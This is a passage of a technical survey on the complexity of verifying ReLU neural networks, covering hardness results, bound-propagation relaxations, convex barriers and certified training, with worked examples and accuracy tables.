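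There is some evidence that verification can be easier in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. They proved several properties, including that the networks are robust around certain inputs and that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Many of the ReLUs did not matter to the search, which made it far smaller than the worst case. They compare this to SAT solvers, which often do reasonably well on problems that are hard in theory.

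This does not make trained networks easy to certify in general. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, even after small random changes to every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. This suggests that the hard cases do not depend on perfectly tuned weights.

The theorem also allows for verifiers that sometimes return "unknown". Such a verifier can be sound and fast on every network and still certify many of the networks that people want to use. But unless P = NP, any sound polynomial-time verifier that returns "violated" only when a counterexample exists must return "unknown" on some queries.

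## Which restrictions keep the problem hard

The coNP-completeness theorem is about exact answers for arbitrary networks, with any number of inputs and exact arithmetic. Most of the obvious ways to give up some of this generality don't lead to a method that is fast in the worst case, but a few do.

### Settling for an approximate radius

Weng and colleagues measure the quality of a certified radius r by the ratio r₀/r, where r₀ is the exact radius. A ratio of 2 means that the certified radius is half the exact one. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n in ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. Here n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, so the theorem concerns even guarantees as weak as a ninth of the exact radius.

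Their proof starts from Set Cover, the problem of finding the fewest subsets from a given list that together contain every element. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm gets within a factor of about ln N of the minimum for N elements. The clause-counting network from the hardness proof shows how this can turn into a question about distance. Give each subset an input, and give each element a clause that joins the subsets containing it by "or". Centre the query at the origin, where every input is "false", and let the value of each input start rising at 0.99 instead of ½. Selecting a subset then costs at least 0.99 in ℓ1 distance, and the class changes only once the selected subsets cover everything. The exact radius is therefore within 1% of the size of the smallest cover. (This version gives a smaller constant in front of the logarithm than Weng and colleagues obtain, because the network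 also needs neurons for the subsets.)

Adding a third class to the original 3-SAT network rules out much larger approximation ratios. The new class has the score m · ReLU(x₁ − R), where m is the number of clauses and R is a large constant. If the formula is satisfiable, the ℓ∞ radius is at most ½. If it is unsatisfiable, class 2 has the highest score at least until x₁ exceeds R, so the radius is at least R − ½. Any algorithm with a guaranteed ratio below 2R − 1 could therefore decide 3-SAT. R can be as large as 2ⁿ, which takes only about n bits to write, so it is NP-hard to approximate the radius even within an exponential factor.

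Approximating the margin instead of the radius is also hard, but for a simpler reason. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that approximating the maximum of a network with one hidden layer is hard for every multiplicative factor. They choose the output bias so that the maximum is 1 if the answer to the problem they reduce from is yes, and at most 0 otherwise. An estimate within any factor has the right sign, so it gives the answer to that problem. The sign of the smallest margin likewise answers a robustness query, so estimating that margin to within any factor is as hard as deciding the query.

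Even so, on small networks where the exact radius was known, Weng and colleagues' own fast algorithms came within a factor of two to three of it.

### Networks with few inputs

A neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. With d inputs, n boundaries divide the input space into at most about nᵈ cells, and the activation pattern is constant within each cell. An algorithm can therefore list the cells and solve a linear program in each. In the two-input network, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 make four cells, one for each of the four patterns checked earlier. For deeper networks, Froese and colleagues show that each additional hidden layer of width n adds d to the exponent.

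For any fixed d this is polynomial in n, but it grows quickly with d. The table gives nᵈ for one hidden layer and the time needed to solve that many linear programs at a million per second.

| Inputs d | n = 100 neurons | n = 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ (0.01 seconds) | 10⁶ (1 second) |
| 3 | 10⁶ (1 second) | 10⁹ (17 minutes) |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ (2.8 hours) | 10¹⁵ (32 years) |
| 10 | 10²⁰ (3 million years) | 10³⁰ (3 × 10¹⁶ years) |

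The true number of cells is smaller, roughly nᵈ/d! when n is much larger than d. With 1,000 neurons and only ten inputs, compared with 784 for an MNIST image, checking them all would still take nearly nine billion years.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm whose running time confines d to a separate factor, as in 2ᵈ · n². At d = 10 and n = 1,000, this is about a billion steps, compared with 10³⁰ for nᵈ. A problem is W[1]-hard if such an algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class W[1]. That class includes the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has k nodes that are all connected to each other, with k in the role of d. Researchers widely believe that the clique problem has no such algorithm.

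W[1]-hardness alone would still allow a running time such as n^(√d), a huge improvement over enumerating the cells. The Exponential Time Hypothesis rules this out too. This conjecture, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n. It implies that the exponent for the clique problem must grow in proportion to the clique size k, and Froese and colleagues extended this result to networks. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output in time ρ(d) · N^o(d), where N is the length of the network's description and ρ is any function. Enumerating the cells is therefore essentially optimal, although a better constant in the exponent, such as n^(d/2), remains possible.

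The 3-SAT construction could not have shown this, because it uses one input per variable. Froese and colleagues instead start from a version of the clique problem in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. Their network needs only one input per colour, because the value of a single real input can select one node even from thousands.

The nodes have whole-number labels chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. Suppose that the first colour has nodes 1 and 2, the second has nodes 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 2 to 4. The network adds up two kinds of narrow spike, each of height 1 and made from three ReLUs:

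- for each colour, a spike wherever that colour's input equals one of its labels
- for each pair of colours, a spike wherever the sum of their inputs equals the sum of the labels of two connected nodes

At the input (2, 4), both labels are valid and their sum, 6, belongs to the edge, so the output is 3. At (1, 4), the sum is 5, which belongs to no edge, so the output is 2. In general, a clique gives an output of k + k(k − 1)/2, with 1 for every colour and 1 for every pair of colours. If there is no clique, the output is at least 1 lower, because it can exceed that lower level only if every term is positive, and the inputs would then be so close to valid labels that they identify a clique. Comparing the output with a constant score halfway between the two levels gives a robustness query for a large enough box. The box is centred at a point with half-integer coordinates, where the spikes for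 single colours are all zero.

A small input dimension does make some related problems easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network always gives different outputs for different inputs is also coNP-complete, but that for a single ReLU layer the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension.

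### Adding random noise to the weights

The networks in hardness proofs have carefully chosen weights, so a little noise might destroy whatever makes them hard. Smoothed analysis tests this idea. An adversary picks the instance, random noise then changes every number in it slightly, and the running time is averaged over the noise. This approach explained why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice.

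Exact ReLU verification stays hard when small random noise is added to the network's parameters. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, then rounds the results and clips them to between −2 and 2. The networks have one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and at most three inputs per hidden neuron, and the input region is a box with sides of length 1. Even then, no complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every original network unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of questions that a randomised algorithm can answer in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Most researchers expect that NP is not contained in BPP.

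The earlier clause-counting network is not enough to prove this, because its margin is ½ however many clauses there are, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian therefore uses Håstad's stronger result about 3-SAT, that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false.

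His network has four ReLUs per clause. Three of them contribute ⅓ for each true literal, and the fourth subtracts ⅓ for each true literal after the first, so a true clause contributes ⅓ however many true literals it has. Fractional inputs again never score higher than the assignment they round to. For m clauses, the maximum output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 3m/10 in the other case. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on either side. (Estimating the maximum with an additive error below m/60 is therefore NP-hard as well.)

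The noise can shift the output by at most a weighted sum of the changes to the parameters. The weights add up to at most 23m and the average size of a change is about 0.0004, so the bound on the shift averages about 0.009m, which is below the margin of 0.0167m. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. The algorithm would build the network, add the noise, run the verifier and stop it if it took far longer than expected.

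Soltanalian's computations illustrate why the margin has to grow. He joined up to 128 copies of a small block of clauses and measured how much noise his bound on the shift allowed. As he added blocks, the allowable noise stayed at about 0.0011 if every block contributed to the margin, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 if only one did. The theorem does not cover much larger noise, and at a standard deviation of 0.063, adding more blocks no longer made the original answer reliable. The theorem also does not rule out that noise speeds up a particular verifier on particular networks.

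### Finite-precision arithmetic

Real computers store numbers with finitely many bits and round the results of calculations, so even the order of additions can affect the result (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) examines how this affects the complexity of verification. Its table covers two kinds of condition on inputs and outputs. Linear conditions are lists of linear inequalities, which are enough to express an ℓ∞ robustness query. Bit-vector conditions can refer to individual bits. The complexity classes in the table are for the problem of finding a violation.

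| What the question specifies | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A network already stored in a finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An exact network and a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| An exact network and a floating-point format with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| An exact network and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

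PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXPTIME is like NP, but with exponentially long proofs and exponential time to check them.

For a network stored in a finite format, one can prove that deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP by guessing the counterexample itself, as in Marro and Lombardi's proof. The problem stays hard because the constructions need very little precision. For example, in fixed-point arithmetic with a single fractional bit, each input to the clause-counting network can only be 0, ½ or 1 inside its box. The network computes every value exactly if the format has enough bits for the largest sum, so the robustness query remains coNP-complete.

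The harder entries in the table arise when the problem instance specifies a bit-width but doesn't include numbers of that width. "One million bits" takes a few characters to write, but a network input of that precision is a million bits long, so guessing it could take exponential time. For fixed-point numbers, Alsmann and colleagues read the input one bit at a time and store only the carries and rounding information. This needs little memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE. Floating-point addition must first shift one number to align it with the other, and when exponents can be large, the shift may be too long to store.

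*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had already proved the PSPACE-hardness. Alsmann and colleagues say that its result may suggest that quantisation makes verification harder, but they attribute the increase to bit-vector conditions. More precisely, their table shows that these conditions raise the complexity only when the bit-width is a separate part of the question. The NP-completeness result for linear conditions with a separate bit-width seems less secure than the rest, because the proof limits the length of the guessed input with a theorem about exact linear programs and does not show why the limit still holds after rounding.

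Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead compared with existing solvers. But two problems in the same complexity class can differ greatly in how hard they are to solve in practice. In 2020, the quantised networks that exact methods could handle were still significantly smaller than the real-valued ones.

### Restrictions that do help

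If every activation function is the identity, the network is one linear function plus a constant, and a single linear program can check each margin. Verification is therefore in P for these networks, however deep they are.

A ReLU network with few unstable neurons is almost as easy. If u neurons can switch within the region, at most 2ᵘ activation patterns are possible, and a verifier can solve a linear program for each. The four-clause network has 8 unstable neurons, so it has at most 256 patterns. A network with 20 has at most about a million. The method runs in polynomial time whenever u grows no faster than the logarithm of the network's size.

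Input-convex networks are easy to certify in some cases and hard in others. Their weights are non-negative in every layer after the first, which makes each score a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the input. A linear program can find the minimum of such a function over a box, so certification is easy if the original class has a convex score and its rivals have constant scores. If the roles are reversed, the verifier has to maximise a convex function, which is NP-hard in general. Soltanalian's example encodes Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The network adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all the edges, using two ReLUs for each, and its maximum over the unit box is the size of the largest cut. The two-input network also has a convex rival against a constant, so it is easy to solve more because it is small than because its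 scores are convex.

Depth can also determine whether a problem is hard. Checking whether a network outputs zero everywhere takes polynomial time with one hidden layer but is NP-hard with two. Froese and colleagues showed that the two-layer case is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. Their proof adds one ReLU after the output of a network with one hidden layer. The new network has a nonzero output for some input exactly when the original has a positive output for some input.

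### When the weights are uncertain

Verifying identity networks stops being easy if their weights can vary, either because of the memory faults mentioned earlier or because analogue hardware reproduces every weight slightly inaccurately. Wurm asks whether some choice of weights within given intervals and some permitted input together lead to an unsafe output. In Soltanalian's work, by contrast, noise changes the weights once, before verification, and the verifier then treats them as constants.

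In a small example, the input is fixed at 1 and two weights, p and q, are uncertain, each between ½ and 2. One node computes p, another computes q, and a third multiplies the first node's value by q to give pq. Suppose the output is unsafe when pq = 1 and p = q + 1. The only solution is p = (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, and q = p − 1, about 0.618. Both numbers are irrational, so the unsafe weights can't be written exactly as fractions or finite decimals, and the usual method of guessing a counterexample and checking it fails.

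Larger networks of this kind can express any system of equations of the forms a + b = c and ab = 1, with every variable between ½ and 2. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is as hard as deciding it for arbitrary polynomial systems, which gives Wurm's hardness result mentioned earlier. The class ∃ℝ consists of all problems that reduce to this one in polynomial time. Nobody has shown that ∃ℝ lies inside the polynomial hierarchy. Unless it does, uncertain weights put the problem outside the hierarchy even for identity networks, for which it is in P when the weights are fixed.

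The problem stays hard even with more accurate hardware, because Wurm's theorem still holds if the width of every interval shrinks like any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. The proof requires some weights to appear on two connections, as q does in the example. Convolutional layers share weights in this way, but the complexity is unknown for networks without shared weights. It is also unknown when only one weight is uncertain.

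### What worst-case results predict for trained networks

Like the coNP-completeness theorem, these results do not give a running time for any given trained network. Soltanalian says that his result does not predict how long verifiers take on networks trained on a particular kind of data. He also leaves open the possibility that training could produce margins that make exact verification easy, which would have to be tested by measuring trained networks.

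The theorems are more useful for judging claims about tools. Unless P = NP, for example, no polynomial-time verifier can always certify a radius at least a tenth of the true radius. A developer's promise of such a verifier can be true only if it relies on some property of the networks, so it is reasonable to ask which property.

The number of unstable neurons, u, is a natural parameter to restrict, and it depends on both the network and the query. A network with 10,000 neurons might have only 15 unstable ones in a small box around some image, so verification would take at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 linear programs. In a larger box around the same image, it might have several hundred, and the bound of 2ᵘ linear programs would be too large to be useful. A verifier can estimate u before searching by computing lower and upper bounds on the weighted sum entering each neuron. Any neuron whose two bounds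 have the same sign is stable.

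## Proving robustness with bounds that may be too loose

The bounds that sort neurons into stable and unstable can also answer many robustness queries without search. A verifier propagates them to the output, where they give a lower bound on the margin over each rival class. It returns "holds" if all these lower bounds are positive, and "unknown" otherwise.

Most steps in this calculation allow for values that the network cannot produce, which can loosen the bounds. Methods differ in how loose they leave the bounds and how much computation they use to tighten them.

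### Interval propagation

The cheapest method keeps a lower and an upper bound for each node and ignores all connections between nodes. The literature calls it interval bound propagation, or IBP. Suppose that each value entering a layer lies within rᵢ of a centre μᵢ. If the layer has weights W and biases b, its weighted sums have

centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. ReLU then turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

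For the two-input network from earlier, with centre (0, 0) and ε = 1, both weighted sums have centre 0 and half-width 1 + 1 = 2. So h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, y₂ is at most 4, and the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so the query holds, but the interval bound is too loose to prove it. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1), so y₂ never reaches 4. For general ε the bound is 2.5 − 4ε, which gives the certified radius of 0.625 mentioned earlier.

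Intervals lose information even without ReLUs. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ have equally wide intervals. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next recovers x₁ and x₂ by taking half the sum and half the difference of those two outputs. The values of x₁ and x₂ are unchanged, but their intervals are now twice as wide. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals would be 1,024 times too wide.

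Verifiers remove some of the slack at the output by subtracting the scores algebraically before bounding the result. If y₁ were 2.5 + h₁ instead of 2.5, bounding the two scores separately would again give a margin of at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. But the margin is 2.5 + h₁ − h₁ − h₂ = 2.5 − h₂, which is at least 0.5.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron's output h depends on its weighted sum z. For an unstable neuron, whose z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the triangle relaxation replaces h = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

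- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These constraints describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) Stable neurons need no relaxation. Every constraint is now linear, so a linear program can minimise the margin.

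At ε = 1 both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 and h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 2)/2. Adding these gives y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels. So y₂ is at most 3 and the margin is at least −0.5, which is better than −1.5 but still not positive. For general ε the bound on y₂ is 3ε, and the certified radius is 2.5/3, about 0.833.

One solution of the linear program is the input (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5. Running the network on (1, 0) gives h₁ = h₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2, so this apparent counterexample is an artefact of the relaxation.

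The linear program also needs l and u for every neuron. Computing the tightest values that the relaxation can provide requires solving two more linear programs per neuron, each covering all the earlier layers. For a network with 10,000 neurons, that could mean solving 20,000 linear programs before the verifier bounds the margin.

### Propagating linear bounds backwards

Weng and colleagues avoid linear programming by placing each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines:

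u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. Their algorithm, Fast-Lin, starts with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper line, and each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line. It then writes the weighted sums in terms of the previous layer, and repeats until only the inputs remain. For the two-input network at ε = 1 this takes one step:

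2.5 − h₁ − h₂ ≥ 2.5 − (z₁ + 2)/2 − (z₂ + 2)/2 = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5.

In general the result is a linear function a·x + c. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ box around x̄ is a·x̄ + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of a replaces ‖a‖₁, so the method handles ℓ2 distance just as easily. For the two-input network, it certifies an ℓ2 radius of about 1.04, while the true radius is 1.25.

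In Weng and colleagues' experiments, Fast-Lin and a related algorithm based on Lipschitz bounds were 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods that solve linear programs. Their certified radii were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming, and always within 35%. Certifying networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons took tens of seconds on a single processor core.

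The lower line does not have to be parallel to the upper one. For any slope a between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) ≥ az. CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods from 2018 and 2019, set a to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. In the two-input network the choice makes no difference, because both neurons lower the margin and only their upper lines matter. But suppose that a margin contains the term ReLU(z) − 0.3z, with z between −2 and 2. This term is never negative. The four slopes below give different lower bounds for it:

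| Slope a | Linear lower bound | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3z | −0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (Fast-Lin) | 0.2z | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.7z | −1.4 |

No fixed rule finds the best slope every time, so newer tools improve the slopes by gradient ascent. Every setting along the way gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop when the bound becomes positive or time runs out. If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the triangle relaxation's linear program.

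Zonotopes work forwards instead. They write each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns e₁, e₂, …, each between −1 and 1. Weighted sums of such expressions are exact, and each unstable ReLU adds one new unknown to cover the gap between Fast-Lin's two lines. At ε = 1, with x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂,

- h₁ = ½e₁ + ½e₂ + ½ + ½e₃
- h₂ = ½e₁ − ½e₂ + ½ + ½e₄
- y₂ = e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄

The unknown e₂ cancels, and y₂ is again at most 3.

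The costs differ much more than the results for this small network suggest. The table assumes L layers of n neurons each.

| Method | Margin bound at ε = 1 | Certified radius | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 0.625 | two runs of the network |
| Zonotopes | −0.5 | 0.833 | one forward pass, with an extra unknown for each unstable neuron |
| Backward linear bounds | −0.5 | 0.833 | L²/2 products of n × n matrices, repeated for each change of slopes |
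| Triangle, by linear programming | −0.5 | 0.833 | up to two linear programs per neuron |
| Exact | 0.5 | 1.25 | exponential in the worst case |

### The single-neuron barrier

Better slopes or intermediate bounds cannot raise the lower bound above −0.5 in this example, because l = −2 and u = 2 are already exact and the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of one ReLU. Every convex method that relaxes neurons one at a time therefore gives a lower bound of −0.5 or less. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier.

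A smaller example is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which computes the larger of two inputs. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. According to a 2024 theorem of Baader and colleagues, no ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs has exact triangle bounds on every input box.

One remedy is to relax several neurons together. In the two-input network, h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2 at ε = 1. A joint relaxation of both neurons can include this constraint, which makes the margin bound exactly 0.5. Tools that use joint relaxations get tighter bounds in practice. This raised the question of whether relaxing enough neurons together would remove the barrier, given sufficient computation.

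Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that it does not. They studied the best conceivable layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the smallest convex set around everything that a whole layer can do. Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1:

- v₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- v₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
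- f = |v₁ − 1| + |v₂ − 1|, with each absolute value built from two ReLUs

The output f is never less than 1. If v₁ and v₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f = 2 − v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1. If either is zero, its term contributes 1 to f.

However, the input (−1, −1) gives (v₁, v₂) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where f would be 0. The analysis of later layers uses only the convex set, so it cannot exclude the midpoint, and the lower bound on f is 0. If a rival class had the constant score 0.5, the query would hold with a margin of 0.5, but no layer-by-layer convex relaxation could prove it. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

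A relaxation that covered all the layers of this small network would be exact. Mao and colleagues show that relaxations covering several layers at a time can still be inexact. They add layers that pass v₁ and v₂ on unchanged, until no group of layers covered together contains both the start and the end of the calculation. This works even if the relaxation covers 99% of a network's layers at a time. Only a relaxation that covers all of them is always exact, and using one amounts to solving the original problem. The result extends to other activation functions such as tanh, so Mao and colleagues propose the name "universal convex barrier".

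The theorem shows that every such relaxation fails on some network. It does not establish how often this happens on trained networks, where relaxing several neurons together may still be worth the extra computation.

### Two ways back to exact bounds

Mao and colleagues give two ways to make layer-by-layer relaxations exact. One is to cut the input region into pieces and bound each piece separately, an idea complete verifiers also use. In the counterexample, cutting the box in half along x₂ = 0 raises the lower bound from 0 to ⅔, which already exceeds the rival's 0.5. Cutting it into four pieces, according to whether v₁ and v₂ are on or off, gives the exact minimum of 1.

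In general, the bounds are exact if every layer maps each piece to a convex set. This always holds for a piece with a single activation pattern, because the network is linear there, so exact bounds never need more pieces than there are activation patterns and can need far fewer. Mao and colleagues give an example in which their strongest relaxation takes exponentially less time than splitting with DeepPoly.

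Interval bounds can be far worse. The network x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) also computes the larger input, but splitting the unit square into finitely many boxes never gives an exact upper bound on its output. One box must contain the corner (1, 1), and if its x₁ values start at p < 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 + (1 − p), while the true maximum is 1.

The other way is to add neurons to the network without changing the function it computes. Mao and colleagues prove that for every network and region, there is an equivalent network whose layer-by-layer bounds are exact. The extra neurons carry the input values forward to later layers. But copying the inputs forward would not be enough to fix the counterexample, because the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2) would be paired with the midpoint of the two inputs, which is itself a valid input.

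As stated, the theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because it fixes the region in advance. One can therefore clamp the network's output between its true minimum and maximum over that region. This leaves the output unchanged within the region and lets even interval propagation compute exact bounds, but it requires already knowing the minimum and maximum. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly yield a practical algorithm.

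Their treatment of the maximum function is more convincing. For x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, they relax the ReLU's output c together with x₂. This adds the constraint c ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the exact upper bound of 1 on the output c + x₂. With one hidden layer, the same kind of relaxation is also exact on every other box, which no single-neuron relaxation can achieve.

### Training networks to have tight bounds

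A network can also be trained to be easier to certify. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs that an attack finds, does not usually achieve this. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ distance 2/255, or two brightness levels. A strong set of attacks failed on 73.26% of the test images, but a complete verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500.

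Certified training puts the bounds into the training loss. The usual loss for an image is

log(1 + Σₖ e^(−mₖ)),

where mₖ is the margin of the true class over rival k. If we replace each margin with a lower bound that holds over the whole region, we get an upper bound on the loss at every point of the region. Gradient descent can then reduce this quantity. For the two-input network at ε = 1, the loss is 0.08 at the centre and 0.47 at the worst point in the box, while interval bounds give 1.70.

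The same network shows how training can tighten the bounds, and why this may hurt accuracy. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − wx₂), where w has been 1 so far. The interval bound on the margin at ε = 1 is 2.5 − 2(1 + |w|). As w shrinks from 1 to 0, this bound rises from −1.5 to 0.5, while the true minimum stays at 0.5. At w = 0 the bound proves robustness, but the network ignores x₂. If x₂ helps distinguish the classes, the network will make more mistakes on unmodified inputs.

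Intervals have worked best for training networks, even though other relaxations are tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, cites Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. Under the slope rule in CROWN and DeepPoly, for example, a tiny change in the weights can switch a slope from 0 to 1, which makes the bound jump.

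Training on interval bounds alone restricts the network too much, so recent methods mix them with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) · (loss on an adversarial example) + α · (loss from interval bounds),

and SABR computes interval bounds only over a small box around an adversarial example. Neither quantity bounds the true worst case, but this does not affect the final certificates, because a verifier checks the finished network separately. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a related loss. Lowering it steadily raised accuracy on unmodified images. Certified accuracy rose too at first, then fell sharply.

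Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network with the same architecture already trained adversarially. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains it to give the teacher's output probabilities even on adversarial examples. Matching these probabilities sets a finite target for each margin, whereas the usual loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

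### What certified training costs in accuracy

Melis and colleagues compare each AD-CERT network with its teacher. The accuracies in this table are for unmodified images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Teacher | AD-CERT | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 0.22 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 9.46 |
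| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 19.86 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 6.72 |

The AD-CERT networks lose some accuracy but are far easier to certify. The verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images on any of the teachers, even with 1,000 seconds per image. The AD-CERT networks are not much harder to attack, though. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, known attacks failed on 68.39% of the images for the AD-CERT network, slightly fewer than the 72.41% for its teacher.

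### The best certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reran several older methods after systematically searching over training settings such as the learning rate, α and the size of the training region. Some of the retuned methods beat newer ones. The table gives the highest certified accuracy reported for ReLU networks on a full test set by Kaulen and colleagues, Melis and colleagues, or De Palma. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

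| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unmodified images | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.53% | 99.25% | AD-CERT |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.00% | 98.52% | intervals, retuned |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.20% | 79.21% | AD-CERT |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.84% | 53.69% | AD-CERT |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 30.67% | 39.75% | MTL-IBP, retuned |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 14.12% | 28.62% | CC-Dist, average of six runs |

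Kaulen and colleagues found that repeating the same training with different random seeds could change results by about half a point, so they count only larger differences between methods as significant. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain interval training reached 35.35% after retuning, and several years of newer methods have improved on that by at most half a point. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius.

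SortNet, a 2022 network that does not use ReLUs, still has a higher figure, 40.39%. Its design guarantees that no score changes faster than the input, so certificates follow directly from the margins. *LipNeXt* (2026), by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, extends this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters and reports certified accuracy on ImageNet up to 8% higher than earlier networks of this kind at ε = 1. LipNeXt's layers preserve Euclidean length, so its certificates are for ℓ2 distance and we cannot compare them with the table.

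Many published figures for certified accuracy also overstate the share of new images that the verifier would certify, although each certificate remains valid for its own image. Researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their figures comparable. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, the trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

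These percentages come from complete verification as well as from the bounds. For one MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 51.35% from incomplete methods and 63.24% after complete verification. For another network at 8/255, the figures are 34.64% and 35.44%, so complete verification adds much less at the larger radius.

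## Exact verification by splitting into cases

When the lower bound on the margin is negative, a complete verifier must find out whether a counterexample exists or the relaxation was too loose. It does this by splitting the query into two cases, one with an unstable neuron fixed on and the other with it fixed off, so that the neuron no longer needs a relaxation.

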